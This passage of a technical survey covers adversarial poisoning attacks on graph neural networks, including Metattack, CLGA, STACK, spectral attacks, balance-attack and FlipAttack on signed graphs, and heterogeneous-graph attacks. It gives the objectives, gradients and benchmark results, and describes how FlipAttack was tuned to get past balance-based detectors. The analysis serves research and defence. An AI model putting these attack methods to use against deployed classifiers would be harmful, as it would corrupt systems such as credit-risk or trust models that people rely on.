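Zhang and colleagues designed CLGA to leave features unchanged, partly because some graphs have none. For PolBlogs, they gave each blog a vector of 32 random numbers, which distinguishes the blogs less sharply than the identity matrix does. Any two rows of the identity matrix have a cosine of zero, while two random vectors of this length typically have a cosine of about ±0.18 if the numbers are centred on zero.

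In their tests on PolBlogs, CLGA did more damage than Metattack at all three budgets. DICE, which uses class labels but no node features, did more damage than both at the 5% and 10% budgets.

Despite this result, other experiments on PolBlogs suggest that Metattack does not rely on informative features. In Zügner and Günnemann's own tests, Metattack raised a GCN's error rate on PolBlogs about three times as much as DICE did. *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (Lin, Blaser and Wang, 2021) tested Metattack on four graphs with a 5% budget. The error rate rose most on PolBlogs, from 12.8% to 47.8%.

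The victim model, GCA, is a more likely reason for Metattack's poor result in the CLGA tests. GCA's accuracy on PolBlogs was only 80% to 82% after the weakest attacks, while an ordinary GCN reaches about 95% on the clean graph. With random features, GCA probably learned less from the edges even without an attack, so flips chosen to mislead a GCN could do less damage. Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether Metattack's surrogate received the same random vectors.

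Neither attack needs informative features to run or to do damage. The PolBlogs results can't show whether such features would make the edge flips more damaging, because PolBlogs also differs from the citation graphs in density and number of classes. To test this directly, one could run the same attack on Cora twice, once with the papers' words as node features and once with the identity matrix.

### Why attacks join dissimilar nodes

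When nodes have features, attackers tend to link nodes whose features differ, as Wu and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019). Their attack accumulates gradients along the path from the original graph to the changed one, much as AtkSE later averaged gradients over several edge strengths. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) reports that most methods for cleaning a graph before training rely on the observations that attackers link nodes with different features and that they add edges more often than they remove them.

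As with CLGA's flips, linking dissimilar nodes changes their averages most and often joins different classes.

Dissimilar features therefore suggest that two nodes belong to different classes. An attacker with labels can find such pairs without using features, as Metattack does on PolBlogs. Features are more useful for this purpose to CLGA, which has no labels.

### Graphs whose edges mostly join different classes

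Linking dissimilar nodes lowers homophily, which harms a model only if it has learned to rely on neighbours having the same class. For example, suppose nodes score 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and every node has four neighbours, all of the opposite class. For a node that scores 1, the average over itself and its neighbours is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. A model trained on this graph learns that a negative average indicates the class that scores 1.

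Adding another neighbour of the opposite class moves the average to −0.67 and makes the correct prediction harder to change. Adding a neighbour of v's own class instead moves it to −0.33, and adding four moves it to 0.11, which changes the prediction. Here the harmful edges join similar nodes and raise homophily.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, whose proof for homophilous graphs appears in the first section, found that the direction on other graphs depends on how many neighbours a node has. This fits their mixed results on the patent graph. They also found that models are more robust if they keep a node's own features separate from the average over its neighbours. Such a model can still use the node's own features when an attacker has corrupted its neighbourhood.

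### The Jaccard filter

Wu and colleagues turned their observation into a defence, GCN-Jaccard, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes before training. For nodes u and v with features that are each 0 or 1, the similarity is

$$J(u,v) = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the features that both nodes have, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those that only one of them has. If two papers contain 20 dictionary words each and share five, their similarity is 5/(15 + 15 + 5) ≈ 0.14. Papers that share no words have a similarity of zero, and the filter deletes any edge between them.

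*DefenseVGAE* (2020) points out that this defence works only when node features are available. Using the identity matrix in place of missing features does not help. Each blog in PolBlogs would then have a single feature that no other blog shares, so every pair would have a similarity of zero and the filter would remove every edge.

The filter is also weak on graphs that do have features. When Mujkanovic and colleagues fitted attacks to each defence, the edges that got past GCN-Jaccard had the same level of homophily as those chosen against an undefended GCN. The attacker could thus find plenty of node pairs from different classes that passed the filter. The researchers conclude that Jaccard similarity is not suited to filtering out edges between classes.

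Against other defences, particularly GRAND, the attacks could link nodes at least as dissimilar as those linked in attacks on a GCN. For every model, most of the changes were edge additions.

### Features from language models

The features in Cora and CiteSeer record only which words a paper contains. Language models can produce features that capture more of a text's meaning. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested whether such features make graph neural networks harder to poison.

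They combined eight ways of producing features with three networks, GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, which gave 24 victim models. Some methods use a large language model to turn a node's text directly into a vector, and others use a smaller model fine-tuned on the texts. In a third group, a large model first writes an explanation of the text, and a smaller one converts the text and the explanation into a vector. The attacker knows the graph, the texts and some of the labels, but not the victim model.

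The study covers six attacks on edges, three of them untargeted, and three attacks that change characters, words or sentences in the texts. Across the attacks, models with language-model features had higher accuracy than a baseline with simpler text features and lost a smaller share of their clean accuracy. The advantage was clearest when the attacker made many changes.

The language models might have been trained on the datasets, including the correct classes, so Ma and colleagues included a graph of papers released after many of these models. They found no systematic link between such leakage and robustness. They attribute the improvement mainly to the features, which encode more information about both the classes and the graph's structure.

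The edge attacks were established methods that were not designed for these models, so the results may overstate how well the models would withstand an attacker who planned for them. Ma and colleagues found that attacking edges and texts together was more effective than attacking either alone. They also used the new features to clean the attacked graphs, which sometimes raised accuracy above its level on the original graph. Better features therefore make the model less dependent on edges and help the defender identify the harmful ones.

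### GF-Attack: edges and features, but no labels

An attacker without labels cannot train a classifier as a surrogate. CLGA trains a contrastive model instead. Other attacks train no model and calculate how flipping an edge changes the way information spreads through the graph.

*A Restricted Black-Box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GF-Attack, which tries to get one chosen node misclassified. It uses the adjacency matrix and the feature matrix, but not labels, predictions or the victim's trained weights. The attacker also has to know what kind of model the victim is, because GF-Attack has one objective for GCNs and another for methods such as DeepWalk.

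The method describes a model as a filter, a matrix calculated from the edges, which multiplies X before any learned weights apply. Chang and colleagues argue that a few strong patterns account for most of the resulting embeddings. GF-Attack measures how much of the filtered features the T strongest patterns leave out, and looks for flips that make this remainder larger. This resembles the loss in the earlier attack on DeepWalk, except that X is now part of it. For a GCN with K layers, GF-Attack maximises an upper bound on the remainder:

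$$\sum_{i>T} (\lambda'_i + 1)^{2K} \;\cdot\; \sum_{i>T} \|u_i^{\top} X\|^2.$$

Here $\lambda'_i$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the changed graph's normalised adjacency matrix, sorted from largest to smallest eigenvalue. In the experiments, the sums cover the 128 smallest eigenvalues. The attack scores every possible flip between the target and another node, then makes the flips with the highest scores.

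Features may matter less to this attack than one would expect from the formula. The published algorithm estimates new eigenvalues for each possible flip but has no step that updates the eigenvectors. If it keeps the clean graph's eigenvectors, the second sum is essentially the same for every flip, and X has almost no influence on which flip ranks highest.

Chang and colleagues allowed one flip per target. On Cora, GF-Attack lowered a GCN's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for RL-S2V and 1.9 for a random flip. On CiteSeer, it took 13 seconds per node, compared with 223 for RL-S2V. Against DeepWalk on Cora, GF-Attack lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, slightly less than the 6.3 for the attack designed for DeepWalk. The comparison does not include Nettack, so it does not show how much weaker GF-Attack is because it works without training labels.

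### STACK: the adjacency matrix alone

Xu, Sun and colleagues introduced STACK (strict black-box attack) in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (2022). It uses only the adjacency matrix. The attacker needs no features, labels or queries, and does not have to know what kind of model the target is. Their example of a target is a bank's internal credit-risk model, which customers can neither inspect nor query.

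STACK covers many models at once with a general filter,

$$S = D^{-\alpha} A D^{\alpha-1},$$

in which A includes an edge from each node to itself and D holds the resulting degrees. Setting α to 1/2 gives the filter in a GCN, and setting it to 1 gives the probabilities of a random walk. Ideally, the attacker would choose flips that change $S^k$ as much as possible, where k is the number of steps over which information spreads. But the best flips would then depend on α, which the attacker does not know. The eigenvalues of S are the same for every α, so STACK instead maximises

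$$\left| \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\lambda'_i)^{2k}} - \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i^{2k}} \right|.$$

The first sum uses the eigenvalues of the changed graph, and the second uses those of the original. This quantity is a lower bound on the change in $S^k$. On three real graphs, the attack's estimate of it correlated with the actual change at 0.85 to 0.91.

The attack draws 20,000 random pairs of nodes, estimates the score of flipping each one, and makes the best flip. It updates the eigenvalues and eigenvectors before choosing the next flip, and recalculates them exactly whenever the accumulated error grows too large. Scoring all flips on the original graph, without these updates, reduced the damage to a GCN on Cora-ML by about a quarter.

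The experiments set k to 1, which makes the objective easy to interpret, because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of $1/(d_i d_j)$ over all entries of A that contain a 1, where $d_i$ is node i's degree. The score therefore depends only on how many neighbours the linked nodes have. Flips at nodes with few neighbours tend to change it most, and such nodes are also easier to mislead. However, two possible edges with the same degrees around them get the same score, even if one joins two classes and the other stays within a class.

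The table shows how far each attack lowered a GCN's Macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes, with 10% of the edges changed. Telecom is a phone-call network of 34,210 users, some of them reported as fraudsters. The white-box attack, PGD, has access to the GCN.

| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepWalk attack | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
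| GF-Attack | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| STACK | 5.3 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| White-box PGD | 11.4 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

STACK did at least twice as much damage as random flips on every graph. It did less than half as much damage as PGD on Cora-ML, more than half as much on CiteSeer and Telecom, and more than PGD on PolBlogs. GF-Attack did no better than random flips in these tests, but it was designed for single targets and Xu, Sun and colleagues had to adapt it.

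STACK's flips also work on very different models. On Cora-ML, they lowered the score of node2vec, an embedding method similar to DeepWalk, by 8.3, and that of label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges, by 7.1. The flips that PGD chose against a GCN lowered these scores by only 1.4 and 1.1.

The Jaccard filter offers little protection against STACK, reducing its effect on a GCN on Cora-ML only from 5.3 to 4.7. Such a filter cannot restore edges that an attack has removed, and it keeps added edges between nodes that share features.

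### The spectral-distance attack

Lin and colleagues also use only the edges in the basic version of their attack, SPAC (short for spectral attack), but they compare the eigenvalues one by one. Their objective is

$$\big\| \text{eig}(L) - \text{eig}(L') \big\|_2, \qquad L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2},$$

where L is the normalised Laplacian of the original graph, L′ is that of the changed graph, and eig lists a matrix's eigenvalues in increasing order. The smallest eigenvalues reflect how the graph divides into clusters. For example, a graph that consists of two separate pairs of linked nodes has the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each separate part. An edge that joins the pairs into a chain changes them to 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, which is a distance of about 0.71. Edges between clusters can therefore score highly, and in a homophilous graph they often join different classes.

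Like PGD, SPAC searches for flips by letting edges vary continuously, then draws whole flips at random. Calculating all eigenvalues at each step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. A faster version uses only the 128 smallest and 64 largest eigenvalues, and estimates how they change between exact calculations. On Cora, this cut the running time from 213 to 75 seconds. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) describes spectral attacks as still rare and dependent on such repeated optimisation. The paper's own method avoids this optimisation, but changes features instead of edges.

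Lin and colleagues trained GCNs on poisoned graphs with 20 labelled nodes per class and tested them on the clean graphs. The table shows the error rate in percent at a 5% budget. BlogCatalog is a social network of 5,196 users with 8,189 features each.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
| DICE | 20.7 | 31.0 | 24.6 | 30.6 |
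| GF-Attack | 19.5 | 30.6 | 20.2 | 33.4 |
| SPAC | 22.2 | 33.8 | 23.4 | 47.8 |
| Meta-Train | 29.0 | 39.2 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| Meta-Self | 42.7 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 59.0 |
| Meta-Self with spectral distance | 48.9 | 50.8 | 47.2 | 59.9 |

SPAC did more damage than GF-Attack on every graph, but much less than Meta-Self. On Cora, it raised the error rate by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 24.3 for Meta-Self. SPAC came closest to Meta-Self on BlogCatalog, where it raised the error rate by 20.2 points and did more damage than Meta-Train.

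PolBlogs helps explain the gap. Neither attack had informative features there, yet Meta-Self raised the error rate by 35.0 points and SPAC by only 10.6. Meta-Self's advantage on PolBlogs must come from its labels and from taking gradients through training. Those gradients probably matter a great deal, because the gap was much smaller when Lin and colleagues attacked a GCN that had already been trained. In that setting on Cora, SPAC raised the error rate to 22.0%, while two versions of PGD, which takes no gradients through training, raised it to 23.7% and 24.9%.

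The spectral distance can also supplement an attack that uses labels. Adding it to Meta-Self's loss raised the error rate on Cora by another 6.2 points, but made little difference on the other three graphs.

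## Signed graphs from 2023: why a different attack was built

The attacks that use only edges were built for ordinary graphs. In a signed graph, every edge also has a positive or negative sign, for example because one user trusts or distrusts another. In *Black-Box Attacks against Signed Graph Analysis via Balance Poisoning*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2023) grant that Metattack and CLGA can be adapted to signed graphs, but call them unsuitable because "they heavily rely on node labels and node features". They propose balance-attack instead, which uses neither.

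### Predicting the sign of an edge

On the trading platform Bitcoin-Alpha, users rate one another as trustworthy or untrustworthy. The resulting graph has 3,784 users and 24,186 edges, of which 93.7% are positive. The usual task on such a graph is link sign prediction, in which a model is given the edges and some of their signs and predicts the other signs. The model classifies edges instead of nodes, so its training labels are the known signs.

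Many models rely on balance theory, an idea from social psychology that relationships among three people tend to include an even number of negative ones. Three friends form a balanced triangle, and so do two friends with a common enemy. If users u and v both distrust w, a model can predict that u and v trust each other. Most triangles in real signed networks are balanced.

An ordinary GCN would handle distrust badly, since it makes neighbours' embeddings more alike. Signed graph neural networks treat trusted and distrusted neighbours differently. The first, the signed graph convolutional network (SGCN), gives each node a positive and a negative vector. A node's positive vector draws on the positive vectors of the nodes it trusts and the negative vectors of those it distrusts. Its negative vector draws on the negative vectors of the nodes it trusts and the positive vectors of those it distrusts.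 The averaging therefore follows the rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend.

### Do the missing labels and features matter?

Users in the common signed datasets have no class labels, so Metattack as published cannot train its surrogate on them. Some signed graphs do have node classes, since *SGPT* (2024), a method for adapting pretrained models to signed graphs, mentions node classification among the uses of signed networks. Even without classes, an attacker could train a surrogate on the known signs and use its predictions for the other edges as pseudo-labels. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies meta-learning to attacks on link prediction, which also concerns edges, but on unsigned graphs.

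In the 2023 paper, Zhou, Lai and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the training graph, including the signs needed for this, but not the model. They call the attack black-box, but by the definitions in the first section it is closer to gray-box, like Metattack, because the signs are the training labels.

The objection about labels does not apply to CLGA, which uses none. The paper's introduction also raises the objection against Nettack, but there it cites Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on DeepWalk, whose general version needs neither labels nor features.

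Missing features are not a serious obstacle either. The four datasets have no attributes, but the signed graph neural networks in the experiments also need a feature matrix, so Zhou, Lai and colleagues gave every node a vector of 64 random numbers. An attacker could do the same for a surrogate, as CLGA's designers did on PolBlogs.

Other parts of the two attacks do need changing:

- **Negative entries.** The adjacency matrix now contains −1 as well as 0 and 1. A GCN's normalisation, if it simply added up each row of A + I, would fail on a node with one positive and two negative edges, because the sum would be zero.
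- **Sign changes.** In these experiments the attacker keeps every edge and only reverses signs. This moves an entry between 1 and −1, so Metattack's factor of 1 − 2a has to become −2a. CLGA's rule for which changes are possible needs a similar correction.
- **The surrogate.** It has to treat trust and distrust differently, as SGCN does. For CLGA, the attacker would also need a contrastive model for signed graphs.

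None of these changes seems impractical. Two of the five victim models in the 2023 experiments, SGCL and UGCL, already use contrastive learning on signed graphs. An attack that only changes signs also has far fewer options to score, because Bitcoin-Alpha has 24,186 edges but almost 7.2 million pairs of nodes.

The damage the adapted attacks would do is harder to estimate. A contrastive loss measures how well a model recognises nodes, which may have little to do with how well it predicts signs. The 2023 experiments don't resolve this because they compare balance-attack only with random sign changes.

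### Balance-attack

Zhou, Lai and colleagues start from the usual two-level optimization problem but abandon it because the attacker knows neither the model nor the signs to be predicted. Metattack handles the same two unknowns with a surrogate model and pseudo-labels. Balance-attack, their alternative, instead tries to reduce the share of balanced triangles, because they reason that signed graph neural networks learn poorly from unbalanced ones.

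This share is called the balance degree:

$$D_3(G) = \frac{\text{Tr}(A^3) + \text{Tr}(|A|^3)}{2\,\text{Tr}(|A|^3)}.$$

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and |A| is the adjacency matrix with every −1 replaced by 1. Tr(|A|³) is the number of three-step routes that return to their starting node. Each triangle provides six of these routes, since a route can start at any corner and go in either direction. Tr(A³) is the same count, except that each route around an unbalanced triangle counts as −1. The formula therefore gives the fraction of triangles that are balanced.

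In a single triangle with three positive edges, both traces are 6, so the balance degree is (6 + 6)/12 = 1. If one edge becomes negative, Tr(A³) falls to −6 and the balance degree is (−6 + 6)/12 = 0.

Finding the best set of sign changes in a large graph is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known that always finds it. Balance-attack therefore makes its choices greedily, using the gradient. A sign change leaves |A| as it was, so the relevant gradient is

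$$\frac{\partial D_3}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{3\,(A^2)_{ij}}{2\,\text{Tr}(|A|^3)}.$$

The entry $(A^2)_{ij}$ is the number of common neighbours of i and j whose two edges to i and j have the same sign, minus the number whose two edges have different signs. Multiplying it by the sign of the edge between i and j gives the number of balanced triangles that contain that edge minus the number of unbalanced ones.

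At each step, the attack considers only edges whose sign matches the sign of their gradient. These are the edges that belong to more balanced triangles than unbalanced ones. The attack flips the sign of the one with the largest gradient. For example, flipping an edge in nine balanced triangles and one unbalanced triangle leaves one balanced and nine unbalanced.

In the single triangle, the gradient is 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 for each of the edge's two entries in the table. Both entries fall by 2, so the predicted change is −1, which equals the actual change. The prediction is exact for any single sign change because no triangle contains the same edge twice, so Balance-attack avoids the errors that affect gradients in the earlier attacks. However, the calculation must treat |A| as a constant. If |A| also varied with the edge, the gradient in this triangle would be zero.

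Zhou, Lai and colleagues reversed ten signs per round in their experiments to save time. This loses some accuracy, because two sign changes in the same triangle cancel out.

### What balance-attack achieves

The four test graphs started with a balance degree between 0.85 and 0.9. Balance-attack lowered it, as intended, to between 0.35 and 0.55 by changing 5% of the signs and to about 0.1 by changing 20%. Changing 20% of the signs at random lowered it only to about 0.65.

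The damage to predictions is smaller but clear. The table shows results for RSGNN, a signed graph neural network designed to tolerate random noise, trained on 80% of the edges. Each cell lists the scores on the clean graph, after random changes to 10% of the signs, and after balance-attack with the same budget. Slashdot is a news site whose users mark each other as friends or foes, and Bitcoin-OTC and Epinions are trust networks.

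| Graph | Positive edges | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 93.7% | 0.882 / 0.773 / 0.680 | 0.684 / 0.583 / 0.512 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 90.0% | 0.892 / 0.824 / 0.713 | 0.755 / 0.678 / 0.585 |
| Slashdot | 74.5% | 0.782 / 0.709 / 0.672 | 0.699 / 0.639 / 0.581 |
| Epinions | 84.4% | 0.828 / 0.771 / 0.734 | 0.726 / 0.675 / 0.643 |

With two classes, micro-F1 is the share of signs that the model predicts correctly. It is misleading on these graphs because so many edges are positive. A model that labeled every edge on Bitcoin-Alpha positive would score about 0.94, more than RSGNN reached on the clean graph. Macro-F1 gives both signs equal weight, so the same model would score only about 0.48. Measured by macro-F1, balance-attack removed most of what RSGNN had learned on Bitcoin-Alpha.

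Random changes are a stronger baseline here than in node classification, because each reversed sign also gives the model a wrong training label. Reversing 10% of the signs in Bitcoin-Alpha at random raises the share of negative edges from 6% to about 15%. Balance-attack could raise it to 16% at most, so its extra damage must come mainly from which signs it changes.

At a 20% budget, balance-attack left the micro-F1 of the other four models lower than random changes did on every graph. The same was true of macro-F1, except for SGCL and UGCL on Epinions. The authors stress that the attack also works on these two models, which they describe as not based on balance theory. In a later paper, however, they say that SGCL uses balance theory to alter its graphs, so UGCL is better evidence for this claim. On Bitcoin-Alpha, UGCL's micro-F1 was 0.920 after random changes and 0.804 after balance-attack.

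### FlipAttack: Metattack's method applied to signs

A signed version of Metattack's method already existed. *Towards Secrecy-Aware Attacks Against Trust Prediction in Signed Social Networks* (Zhu, Michalak and colleagues, 2022) introduced FlipAttack, which reverses the signs of known edges to disrupt trust prediction. The balance-attack paper does not cite it, although Kai Zhou co-authored both. It cites only an earlier line of work on methods that predict a sign from the similarity of two users, which *Adversarial analysis of similarity-based sign prediction* (Godziszewski, Waniek and colleagues, 2024) develops.

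One of FlipAttack's two targets is FeXtra, a logistic regression classifier that describes each edge by nine numbers. Four are the numbers of positive and negative edges at each of its two ends, and one is the number of neighbours the ends have in common. The other four are the numbers of common neighbours for each combination of signs on their edges to the two ends.

FlipAttack calculates all nine numbers from the graph. It splits A into a table of positive edges, A⁺, and a table of negative edges, A⁻, both containing only zeros and ones. For example, entry (u, v) of the product A⁺A⁻ counts the nodes joined to u by a positive edge and to v by a negative one. The loss is then a function of the signs, and the attacker can differentiate it.

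The FlipAttack-meta version follows Metattack closely, taking the gradient through the classifier's training. Zhu, Michalak and colleagues credit Zügner and Günnemann with both the meta-gradient and the pseudo-labels.

| Part of the attack | Metattack | FlipAttack-meta |
|---|---|---|
| Known labels | Classes of the labelled nodes | Signs of the training edges |
| Pseudo-labels | Predicted classes of the other nodes | Predicted signs of the other edges |
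| Features | A given matrix X, held constant | Nine numbers per edge, recalculated from the graph |
| Model used to choose changes | Simplified GCN | FeXtra |
| Change at each step | Add or remove an edge | Reverse a sign |

The two-level method therefore works on signed graphs without node labels or node features. It still needs labels, but the known signs provide them.

A second version, FlipAttack-OLS, replaces the logistic regression with a linear one, whose best weights have an exact formula. This turns the two-level problem into a one-level one, much as in the first attack on DeepWalk. FlipAttack-OLS was more damaging than FlipAttack-meta in almost all tests and took half a second per sign change on Bitcoin-Alpha, compared with four seconds for FlipAttack-meta. Two other versions target POLE, which compares users by random walks that take signs into account.

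On Bitcoin-Alpha, FlipAttack-OLS lowered FeXtra's AUC to 0.50 by changing 10% of the signs. AUC measures how well the model ranks positive edges above negative ones, and 0.50 is no better than guessing. The faster attack on POLE reached the same result with 5%.

One of the baselines in these experiments, GreedyTriads, repeatedly reverses the sign that most reduces the number of balanced triangles. This is essentially the method published a year later as balance-attack. Zhu, Michalak and colleagues report that all versions of FlipAttack clearly outperformed GreedyTriads. But the comparison favours FlipAttack, because FlipAttack had full knowledge of the model it was attacking and GreedyTriads used none.

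### Does an attack have to destroy balance?

FlipAttack also lowers the balance degree, which makes it easy to detect. Zhu, Michalak and colleagues trained a combination of three detectors on 600 clean subgraphs of Bitcoin-Alpha. The combined detector distinguished clean graphs from those attacked by FlipAttack-OLS with an AUC of 0.974.

They then added terms to the attack's objective that penalise lowering balance. With a suitable penalty, the detectors' AUC fell to 0.667, while FeXtra's rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. For the attack on POLE, the detectors' AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.545, and POLE still did no better than guessing. One of the three detectors uses only measures of balance, and its AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.460, so an attack can ruin predictions without an obvious loss of balance.

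This weakens the case for balance as the attacker's target. It also suggests that balance-attack would be easy to detect, since the attack leaves Bitcoin-Alpha with a balance degree of about 0.2 at a 10% budget. Zhou, Lai and colleagues restrict their attack to changes that disconnect no node and preserve the degree distribution, but reversing a sign never disconnects a node or alters that distribution.

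*Adversarial Robustness of Link Sign Prediction in Signed Graphs* (Zhou, Ai and colleagues, 2024) tests both attacks on the same nine existing models by training them on graphs altered by balance-attack or FlipAttack. For Slashdot and Epinions, it uses samples of 2,000 nodes because the attacks need a lot of computing resources on large graphs. The table shows the AUC of four models on Bitcoin-Alpha with 20% of the signs changed. SDGNN combines balance theory with a theory about social status.

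| Model | Clean | Balance-attack | FlipAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGCN | 0.800 | 0.653 | 0.561 |
| SDGNN | 0.856 | 0.718 | 0.632 |
| RSGNN | 0.804 | 0.602 | 0.579 |
| UGCL | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.630 |

At this budget, FlipAttack left a lower AUC than balance-attack in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and graph, but the micro-F1 results were mixed. FlipAttack's changes were chosen to harm FeXtra or POLE, not any of these nine models, so it no longer had the advantage of targeting the model being tested. Its success without that advantage is good evidence that the two-level approach suits signed graphs.

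Zhou, Ai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for targeting balance. They divide what a model can learn about the unknown signs into information from the edges themselves and further information from the known signs. An attacker who only changes signs can reduce only the information from the known signs. This is true even if the changes are random, so it does not show that lowering the balance degree does the most harm.

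The same paper describes FlipAttack as a two-level attack but does not revisit whether Metattack or CLGA could be adapted. Its experiments include neither attack, so the 2023 claim remains untested for CLGA and for a version of Metattack that uses a signed graph neural network as its surrogate.

### Restoring balance does not restore the signs

If attacks lower the balance degree, a defender might try to raise it again. *Adversarial Analysis of Signed Graphs with Balance Theory* (Zhou, 2025) compares this idea with repairing ordinary graphs, where poisoning lowers homophily and a defence can learn a cleaner set of edges. The signed version, balance learning, changes the signs of edges until most triangles are balanced.

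Zhou, Ai and colleagues tested balance learning with SGCN. After balance-attack had changed 20% of the signs on Bitcoin-Alpha, balance learning raised the balance degree from 0.11 to 0.96. But SGCN's AUC fell further, from 0.653 to 0.615, and the share of signs that matched the clean graph fell from 80% to 64%. Across four graphs and two budgets, balance learning lowered the AUC in seven of eight cases.

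Suppose an attacker makes one edge of an all-positive triangle negative. Reversing any of the three signs makes the triangle balanced again, but only one choice restores the original. The other two leave it with two negative edges. The ambiguity grows with the size of the graph. Any division of the nodes into two groups, with positive edges within each group and negative edges between them, makes every triangle balanced, so a connected graph of n nodes has at least $2^{n-1}$ balanced sets of signs. The authors call this problem the "Irreversibility of Balance-related Information".

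### BA-SGCL

Their own defence, BA-SGCL (Balance Augmented-Signed Graph Contrastive Learning), uses contrastive learning with two views, the poisoned graph and a copy with higher balance. It does not try to recover the original signs.

To create the copy, BA-SGCL learns a probability $\Delta_{ij}$ of reversing each sign. It adjusts these probabilities to maximise the balance degree of the average result,

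$$D_3\big(\hat{A} - 2\hat{A} \circ \Delta\big),$$

where $\hat{A}$ here means the poisoned adjacency matrix and ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. A positive edge with a reversal probability of 0.3, for example, has an average value of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The defence then draws actual sign changes from the most probable candidates, usually enough to bring the copy's balance degree above 0.9.

A shared encoder processes both views. Its loss is

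$$L = \alpha L_{\text{con}} + L_{\text{label}},$$

where $L_{\text{con}}$ is a contrastive loss similar to the one CLGA attacks, α sets its weight, and $L_{\text{label}}$ is the cross-entropy on the known signs. The final prediction combines the embeddings from both views. The copy may contain many wrong signs, but the encoder never has to treat it as the true graph.

BA-SGCL had the highest AUC at every budget on all four graphs, under both attacks. Robustness explains more of this lead on some graphs than on others. On Bitcoin-Alpha, BA-SGCL already led the best existing model on the clean graph, 0.894 to 0.865, and its lead was no larger after balance-attack had changed 20% of the signs (0.747 to 0.725). On the Slashdot sample, the lead grew from almost nothing to about 0.05.

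A control experiment supports the use of balance. The control model was the same as BA-SGCL, except that it used a copy with randomly changed signs instead of the balanced copy. When balance-attack changed 20% of Bitcoin-Alpha's signs, the control model's AUC was 0.703, compared with 0.747 for BA-SGCL. But the control model's AUC on the clean graph is 0.836 in one set of results and 0.852 in another, so gaps of one or two hundredths may be noise.

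Neither attack accounted for BA-SGCL when selecting sign changes. Tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues on ordinary graphs suggest that an attack tailored to the defence would do more damage. FlipAttack is a natural starting point because it can already sacrifice some of its effect on predictions for a higher balance degree.

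## Other kinds of graph and task: what has to be replaced

Whether an attack carries over to another setting depends on what the attacker reuses. An attacker can reuse a poisoned graph, by running Metattack or CLGA on an ordinary graph and training a different kind of model on the result. An attacker can also run the same algorithm on the new data, or keep only Metattack's two-level idea of choosing changes by the harm they do to a model trained on the changed graph. FlipAttack worked on signed graphs because it kept the two levels and replaced almost everything else.

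The meta-gradient formula of Zügner and Günnemann requires a model that the attacker can train and differentiate, a loss, and a rule for which changes are allowed. The graph's structure does not have to be a single table of zeros and ones.

### Several types of node and edge

A heterogeneous graph has more than one type of node or edge. A bibliographic graph, for example, may contain papers, authors and subjects, with one relation joining authors to papers and another joining papers to subjects. Each relation r has its own adjacency matrix $A_r$, which can contain a 1 only between nodes of the types that r joins. Usually only one type of node has labels. Feature vectors may also differ in length between node types, so X splits into several matrices.

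If an attacker merged all the types into one graph and ran Metattack on it, some flips would join two authors directly, or an author to a subject, and no relation in the data allows that. The algorithm would also fail at the product XW if papers and authors had features of different lengths. Replacing the surrogate solves both problems. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HeTa*, first convert all features to the same length and then compute

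$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_r \mu_r \hat{A}_r H^{(l-1)}\Big),$$

where the surrogate learns a weight $\mu_r$ for each relation. These weights show where to attack. On the bibliographic graph ACM, removing all author–paper edges lowered the performance of the tested models by up to 23.6%, while removing paper–term edges lowered it by at most 2.8%. HeTa attacks the relation with the largest weight first, although it does so by adding fake nodes instead of flipping existing pairs.

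Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Blackknife*, rewire edges. Each change removes one of the target's edges and adds another of the same relation, so the target keeps the same number of neighbours of each kind. The attacker sees only the targets' own edges and may add links only to the 5% of nodes whose features are closest to those of the target's current neighbours. A surrogate trained on these fragments guides the search. For each possible change, the edge's strength is

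$$w = b + (1-2b)s,$$

where b is 1 for an existing edge and 0 for a missing one, and s grows from 0 to 1 as the attack makes the change. The factor 1 − 2b does the same job as Metattack's 1 − 2a. The attack then maximises

$$J + \lambda_1 R - \lambda_2 C.$$

J is the target's margin on the surrogate, which Nettack also raises. R is the probability that a detector classifies the altered neighbourhood as clean, and C penalises new edges that join less similar nodes than the removed edges did. Gao and colleagues call this a two-level problem, but Blackknife is an evasion attack, and its inner level trains the detector, not the victim.

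The table shows how often each attack changed a correct prediction by HGT, a transformer for heterogeneous graphs, using up to three rewirings or six separate edge changes per target. The row for random rewiring is calculated from the gaps that Gao and colleagues report.

| Attack | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V | 9.8% | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| HGAttack | 40.8% | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| GHAttack | 23.5% | 59.2% | 50.2% |
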